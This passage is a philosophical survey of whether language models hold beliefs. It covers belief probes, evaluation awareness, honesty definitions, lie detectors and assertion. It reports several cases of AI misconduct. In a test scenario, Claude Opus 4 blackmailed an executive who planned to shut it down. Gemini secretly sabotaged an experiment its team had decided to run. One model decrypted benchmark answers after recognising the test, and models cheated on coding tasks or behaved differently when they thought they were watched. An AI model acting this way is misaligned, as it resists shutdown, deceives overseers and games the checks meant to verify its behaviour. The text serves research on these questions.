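In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for the state that connects what a model reads with what it answers. They gave two openly available models statements such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital of France. While a model reasoned about its answer, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which described each state in words. The more often these descriptions mentioned New York rather than Paris, the more dominant the researchers considered the belief that New York is the capital.

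This measure responded to evidence roughly as a belief should. A claim from an encyclopaedia shifted it more than the same type of claim from an anonymous Reddit post. Merely mentioning the wrong answer ("New York is a city") shifted it much less than asserting it. The measure also matched the model's final answer. To test whether the inner state helped to cause the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the state for the answer the model had not chosen. The model's preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. These figures count any movement in that direction, even if the answer stayed the same.

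The models could also report on these states to some extent. After seeing thirty labelled examples, they classified the dominance of one answer as low, medium or high with 34 to 54 per cent accuracy. Guessing would have given 33 per cent.

A representationalist should welcome this evidence, since it identifies something inside the model that influences what it does. But one result makes it doubtful that this is a belief. Instructing the models to treat the user's word as authoritative also made the false answer more dominant, and in both models it did so more than the encyclopaedia did. An employee who must follow the official line may likewise keep it in mind without believing it. Slocum and colleagues had the same problem when their probe classified a falsehood as true in models that were only following a prompt.

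### The email about the affair

In all these studies, the model had no reason to answer differently if the question was not genuine. Safety researchers, however, stage situations in which a model could do harm and watch what it does. They often need the model to take the situation as real, and if it does, they have deceived it.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), in which a model controls the email account of an invented company. The model reads that an executive called Kyle Johnson is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs.

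If Claude took the emails as real, it was more deceived than Truman, whose wife and best friend were real people playing a part, because nobody was playing Kyle. Evans and McDowell would say that Claude therefore had no thought about Kyle, but the general belief that some executive was about to shut it down would be enough to explain the threat.

Anthropic also ran a version in which the instructions told the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said it was in an evaluation 64.8 per cent of the time and in real use 21.4 per cent of the time, and it took no position in the rest. When it said the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of those runs, compared with 6.5 per cent when it said it was being evaluated.

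Claude's statements about its situation therefore predicted its actions. Dispositionalists look for this kind of agreement, but it doesn't show that Claude had a view before it started writing. All 500 runs began with the same text, and the first sentences Claude wrote in each may have shaped the rest, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning. A copy that happened to write "this is real" may then have continued as if it were. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions, and that the model's "true beliefs" remain uncertain.

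Anthropic suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless something makes them consider the question. The high rates of blackmail in the ordinary versions fit this, although they were well above the 55 per cent recorded when Claude considered the question and decided that the emails were genuine. Raising the question may have made Claude more careful even in those cases.

### Recognition that goes unspoken

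By 2026, both American and Chinese models were recognising tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

A model's actions sometimes leave little doubt about what it believes. BrowseComp tests how well models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and then decrypted the answers. For a dispositionalist, this is very strong evidence that the model believed it was being tested, because it drew a conclusion from that belief and acted on it.

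What a model says can be a poor guide to what it recognises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, the newer version identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and the older one 12.5 per cent. Yet the newer version mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for the older one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that a model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them as often as before, or more often.

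Many ordinary beliefs go unspoken too, but asking a model afterwards doesn't settle what it believed at the time, because the question can produce the belief. If a friend asks whether the stranger at the party was flirting with you, you may realise only then that he was.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect from a model's internal states whether it recognises that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In every model, a simple probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The strength of the internal signal hardly correlated with what the model wrote.

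The models may have recognised the tests without saying so, or they may have picked up only on the style of the questions, which differs from that of ordinary requests, without concluding that they were being tested. When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal states towards the "test" side, the model became more likely to write about being tested, so the signal has something to do with the idea of a test.

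To check such methods, researchers need to know already when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that showed in its answers when it took something for a test but rarely mentioned this in its reasoning. None of the detection methods they tried on its internal states was reliable. They consider their model an easy case because it relied on obvious cues.

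### What a recognised test can show

A test is supposed to show what a model would do in real use. Suppose a model in the blackmail scenario doesn't blackmail Kyle. It may think the emails are real and want to avoid harming anyone, or it may think they are a test and want to pass. Both explanations fit what it did, but the first is a reason to trust it outside the test and the second is a reason to distrust it. Blackmail would be ambiguous too, because a model that takes the emails for fiction may be continuing the story.

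In Anthropic's tests, Claude blackmailed the executive in about 19 per cent of runs when those in which it said the scenario was real are combined with those in which it said it was a test. If Claude behaves in real use much as it did when it said the scenario was real, the combined figure is too low by a factor of nearly three.

Recognising a test doesn't always make models behave better, though. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of their new scenarios, a model objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Sabotage was about as common in the runs where it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8). These numbers are too small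 to rule out an effect in either direction. Lynch and colleagues also point out that Gemini may have recognised the test in some of the runs where it didn't say so.

Other results conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a programming task that tempted models to cheat. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of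 days' work.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating "this is a test" as a single belief. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. These results make sense if the models act on a more specific belief about what is being measured. A model has a reason to push past a warning if it thinks researchers are measuring its persistence, but a reason to stop if it thinks they are measuring its caution. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, which may be why it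 had such an effect.

An evaluator therefore needs to know both whether a model recognises a test and what it thinks the test is about. Published figures often leave out the latter. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of tests, a reviewer with access to the model's internal states judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the choices became better or worse as a result. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because it so often said that it was being tested.

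One way around the problem is to deceive the model less. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations between users and an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. The new model is still mistaken if it thinks someone is waiting for its reply, but almost everything else it reads is genuine, so it has much less fabricated material to detect.

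### What prediction leaves open

For an interpretivist, Smolin and Wilder's results come close to settling whether the strongest models have beliefs about the cases they judged. On this view, to have a belief is to behave in ways best predicted by attributing that belief. A model whose thirteen decisions follow from its three estimates therefore has the belief, and no further fact could change that. An interpretivist should still want to see the prediction hold more widely, because the study asked only for single decisions about written cases. A description that predicts a model only while it thinks it is being tested misses something about what it believes.

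A content internalist needs more than this, because two thinkers who are very different inside could give the same answers. A clerk who knows no medicine could look up every reply in a book that a doctor has prepared. The hidden number would predict the clerk's replies as well as it predicts the doctor's, but the opinions about the patients would be the doctor's. Horgan and Tienson would require still more, because they derive content from experience, and correct predictions about bets cannot show whether a model experiences anything.

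Predicting a model's decisions also doesn't fully settle what its belief is about. Smolin and Wilder describe *z* as a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, but *z* would predict the same decisions if the belief were about what a doctor would write after reading the patient's file. We faced the same choice when deciding whether to credit Ada with a belief about a tree or about part of a program. The model's case is easier to make progress on, because we can look for patients about whom doctors are usually wrong and check whether its decisions fit the patients' actual condition or what doctors would write.

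Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. She would probably want to look inside the models, but she would still have to rely on behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had grounds for linking an inner state to a belief about New York only because that state could make the model talk about New York and because strengthening it made that answer more likely.

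## Reading a false assertion by a language model

Suppose a language model tells a user that there was no wind in the harbour yesterday, when a gale blew all day. The model may be sincerely mistaken, as Ben is about the tree. It may have the right answer and say something else. It may be speaking for a persona, such as the captain of a becalmed ship in a story. Or the words may express no belief, and the model may have produced them only because "no wind" is common in such reports.

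The sentence is the same in each case, so the evidence has to come from what the model does elsewhere.

| Diagnosis | Does the model rely on the claim in other tasks? | What would change its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | Yes. It says that a marquee would have been safe | A report from another weather station |
| Says what it doesn't believe | Not where someone would get hurt, or where it doesn't notice the connection | Taking away its reason to mislead |
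| Speaks for a persona | Only while it plays the part | Ending the role |
| No belief | Not consistently | Small changes in the wording of the question |

These signs are rough. Slocum's finetuned models, for instance, often kept an implanted belief when someone argued against it.

In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tried to turn signs of this sort into a test. They distinguished a model's *stated* belief, its answer to a direct question, from its *revealed* belief, which an observer infers from its choices. For example, an observer can test whether a model believes that bananas contain more potassium than apples by asking it to suggest a snack for a man whose doctor wants him to eat more potassium. The researchers then trained models using an evaluator that was systematically wrong about fruit. One of these models, a version of GPT-3.5, said that apples are high in potassium after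 reading that they are low in it, and called them a poor source after reading that they are high in it.

Hofstätter and colleagues call this lying, because the model had to use what the passage said to keep contradicting it. But the model may have learned to automatically reverse whatever it reads about fruit, which wouldn't require any belief about apples. Its choices were also inconsistent. After saying that bananas are green, it suggested a banana to an artist who wanted a splash of yellow, but an apple to a father whose daughter wanted to paint something yellow, her favourite colour.

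### Honest and truthful answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions of honesty and truthfulness, using the example of a weather reporter. Their AI agent reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely. In symbols, if the agent has observed *o*, its answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when

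Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every possible value *y′*,

where Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities.

In the paper, the agent learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A capable agent then stops repeating the reading and uses the other measurements, or how often it is windy there, to work out whether there was wind.

Suppose instead that nobody tells the agent the gauge is faulty. As an invented example, say it is windy on 70 per cent of days and the agent takes the gauge to be right 98 per cent of the time. When the gauge shows "no wind", the agent compares 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 for a calm day with 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for a windy one, so it should be about 95 per cent sure there was no wind. If it says so after a gale, its answer is honest but false. An agent that knows about the fault learns nothing from the reading, so it still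 considers wind 70 per cent likely.

| Agent | Answer | Honest? | Truthful after a gale? | Truthful after a calm day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know that the gauge has jammed | "No wind" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows that it has jammed | "No wind" | No | No | Yes |
| Knows that it has jammed | "Wind" | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent can therefore tell the truth dishonestly, by saying something it thinks is false but that happens to be true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest mistakes with a football referee who thinks someone has bribed his linesmen and so rules against their accurate reports. The uninformed weather reporter makes the opposite error by trusting an instrument it should doubt.

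Under this definition, a flat "no wind" is honest even if the agent thinks calm is only slightly more likely than wind, although most of us would expect it to hedge. The definition also applies only if the agent and the questioner mean the same thing by the question. If Putnam is right, Ada and an engineer who asks her about trees do not. Her answer is her best guess about part of the program, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is an honest answer to what he asked.

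### Why rewarding true answers doesn't guarantee honesty

Developers usually can't observe what an agent believes, so instead of rewarding it for reporting its beliefs, they can reward it for correct answers. This looks promising because Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are correct. Suppose the weather reporter's graders rely on the same wind gauge as the reporter, and the gauge works perfectly throughout training. The reporter could be an honest agent, or it could be one that predicts what its graders will think, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*.

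| Situation | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator | Answer the graders favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, calm day | "No wind" | "No wind" | "No wind" |
| Training, windy day | "Wind" | "Wind" | "Wind" |
| Later, windy day, and only the agent knows that the gauge has jammed | "Wind" | "No wind" | "No wind" |

In training, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor the honest one.

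The main theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favour any one of the agents that do equally well in training, then the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. So such a method cannot guarantee an honest agent if it gives feedback on behaviour alone, even if all the feedback is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because an honest one would lose reward. Hofstätter's models, which learned to say false things about fruit that a biased judge would reward, are a small example.

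The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and honest ones might happen to be among the easier to find. But the developers couldn't confirm this from the agent's record in training. They would have to observe the agent in a situation where they knew better than the evaluator, or look inside it.

### What a probe can find

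A probe, such as the classifier that Slocum and colleagues used, takes as input the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, not the words themselves. Researchers label many statements true or false and record the list for each statement's last word, which can carry information about the whole statement. They then adjust the classifier until it gives high scores to the lists from true statements. If it also works on subjects outside its training, it may have found where the model records what it takes to be true.

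Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt two such methods and found that both failed simple tests. Their probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B, trained on other sets of statements, sorted scientific statements correctly 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

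The other method, which Collin Burns and colleagues devised, needs no labels. It looks for a score *p* that treats a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻ as opposites, by making this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. However, a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without the word "not" and 0 to every sentence with it gets a perfect result without tracking truth at all. Many of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did roughly this, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

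Better training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem of principle. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also widely accepted. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" will do as well on them as one that detects truth. Requiring consistent scores doesn't help, because the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. The two kinds of probe could disagree on statements whose truth we don't know, which is where we most need a probe. A probe can go wrong in the same way as the weather reporter, by learning to predict our labels.

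Even an accurate probe may not read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's opinions, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, what the probe finds counts as a belief only if the model itself uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

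### Lie detectors in 2026

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produce while playing a role. Three models answered questions both as the ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject plain facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the character's instruction. In another test they made the right answer disobedient. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

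The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Right answer is disobedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
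| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe, which also learned from false answers given under orders | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Many of the earlier probes had evidently learned to detect obedience. The researchers designed the new probe's training to remove that confusion, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the characters is a real improvement. Other confusions probably exist that nobody has identified. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed every test for the known confusions but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

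Those models said false things because of their instructions. A model that learned to deceive in training is a harder case, partly because it may not be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

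They then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed in their written reasoning. One took its user to be a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. But when the user asked directly, it denied having any information about her gender. This is good evidence that the model has a belief it doesn't admit to, because the belief affects a task that isn't about gender.

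Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing gives 0.5. For two probes and a method based on unrelated follow-up questions, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its ability, since the researchers had selected lies that were visible there. They acknowledge that such testing is circular, because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a way of detecting a lie, so nobody can test a detector on lies that never show anywhere. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other ways of auditing it.

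In the weather example, the same words are honest from one agent and dishonest from another. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied real cases like this in *The Geometry of Lies*. Models sometimes said "I do not know the answer" truthfully, and sometimes said it in reply to hazardous questions they had been shown to be able to answer. Detectors built by comparing honest and deceptive role-play responded mainly to the wording, so they mostly failed when the wording was identical.

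The researchers then wrote the same denial of knowledge after questions a model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. The difference separated lies from honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. This measures whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it intends to deceive, but it is dishonest to deny knowing something one knows. One weakness is that the two sets of questions differed in subject and form, so a simple text classifier could tell them apart 95 per cent of the time.

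### Whether the model asserts anything

These researchers define lying as stating something one believes to be false. If a model can't state anything, it can't lie, whatever it believes. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) examine whether chatbots make assertions.

Three reasons have been given for thinking that chatbots can make assertions. Part of a chatbot's function is to give people information. It also seems to use sentences for different purposes, since we treat a false sentence in a story that someone requested differently from a false answer to a factual question. Finally, it defends what it has said, explains its reasons and withdraws claims, much as people who make assertions do.

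The objections to saying that a chatbot makes assertions are that it may not understand its words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to keep track of what its listener thinks, and may not be accountable for what it says. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Williams and Bayne explain that, on this view, losing credibility must be *bad* for the speaker. Suppose a thermometer has a button for complaints and recalibrates itself after enough of them. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots are like the thermometer in this respect.

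Some philosophers suggest that a chatbot might speak for the company that runs it, as a child sent to buy flour speaks for her father. But the company has usually not endorsed, or even seen, the particular sentence. Others say that we only pretend that the chatbot asserts things. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot is no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is.

They prefer to call chatbots *proto-asserters*. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting, although she only partly understands her words and the rules for using them. The category resembles Schwitzgebel's account of people in between believing and not believing, and it suits a system that has some features of an asserter and lacks others. It doesn't settle who is responsible for a false statement. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility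 Gaps*, argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

If the weather model is only a proto-asserter, it may be unclear whether its statement "no wind" can be a lie in the full sense. We can still ask whether the model had information that there was wind, and whether it would have used it in another task.

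### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something presents herself as believing it, and here she also denies believing it. If she is only reading the words aloud, she doesn't present herself as believing anything, so saying them isn't odd.

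Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the paradox to test whether language models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models sentences built from 200 propositions, all spoken by someone called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." With one exception, the models, like people, ranked such sentences as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than plain contradictions. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models more willing to accept them.

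In the reading-aloud test, a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this setting changed the share of sentences that the models marked as making sense.

| What Robin says | Models that reason first | Models that answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
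| An ordinary, coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

Robin doesn't read "It's my turn" from the worksheet, so it is still an assertion and still odd. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether she was asserting or reading.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in. Each model rated how likely she would be to say various things in each situation (the speaker's task), and separately judged which situations she might be in when she said them (the listener's task). A listener who reasons about speakers should consider only the situations in which it thinks a speaker would say the sentence.

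The models' ratings as speakers and as listeners often didn't match. Suppose Robin has seen the engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." As listeners, they treated a situation like Robin's as a possible explanation for someone saying that sentence. Mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about Moore's paradox. The Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning.

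The listeners may be right about the walkway, since some philosophers think that a person with good evidence and a persistent fear can properly say both things. The study shows that the models' two sets of judgements differ, but not which set is wrong. It also tested only how models judge Robin's words, and it didn't put the speaker and listener questions to people. A model might be bad at explaining what assertion requires of Robin and still avoid asserting what it doesn't believe itself.

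### Which entity holds the belief

Qwen3-32B learned from documents that Qwen3 holds a false belief. It then said that Qwen3 held the belief, but it often gave the true answer even when told that it was Qwen3. In the first person, these answers would combine into "I believe this, but it is false", which is much like Moore's sentence. The answers are consistent if the system that gives them and the character it describes are different believers.

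At least three things could be the believer. The *trained network* is the fixed set of numbers that every conversation with a model uses. A *conversation* is one run of that network on one text. The *persona* is the character the model answers as.

Attributing the belief that Paris is in France to the network makes sense, because that belief affects nearly every conversation in which it matters. Attributing beliefs about yesterday's wind to the network makes little sense. Suppose one user mentions that the gauge has jammed and another doesn't. The same network produces both answers, but "no wind" would be dishonest in the first user's conversation and honest in the second's. Researchers who define lying already disagree about whether the belief must be present in the conversation itself. Cooney and colleagues count a model's statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in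 the context in which it speaks, and they note that others accept a belief that it holds in any context.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it says that the Earth is flat, although an actor who said so on stage would not. The researchers chose this definition for safety, because a false claim can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it. The definition suits a tool for catching falsehoods, but when judging whether anyone was dishonest, it matters that the flat-earther character is saying what it is supposed to believe.

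*When role playing do models believe what they say* reports Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it, and looks for this difference in models playing Darwin and 14 other historical characters. Only telling Llama 3.3 70B who it was made it identify itself as the character every time, but changed its internal representation of truth very little.

Training the model on 300 answers in character did little more. On a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62 per cent of the time and relied on them in other reasoning 70 per cent of the time. Even when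 the role was shallow, the probes scored the character's own errors as less false than errors the character would have rejected.

The probes may be measuring something other than belief, but the behaviour supports the same conclusion. For a dispositionalist, a persona has its own beliefs to the extent that its opinions affect what the system defends and infers, as well as what it says in character. A Darwin persona created by prompting has few of these dispositions, and one created by thorough training has many more. Both could give the same false answer about the luminiferous ether, the medium once thought to carry light, with only the trained persona coming close to believing it.
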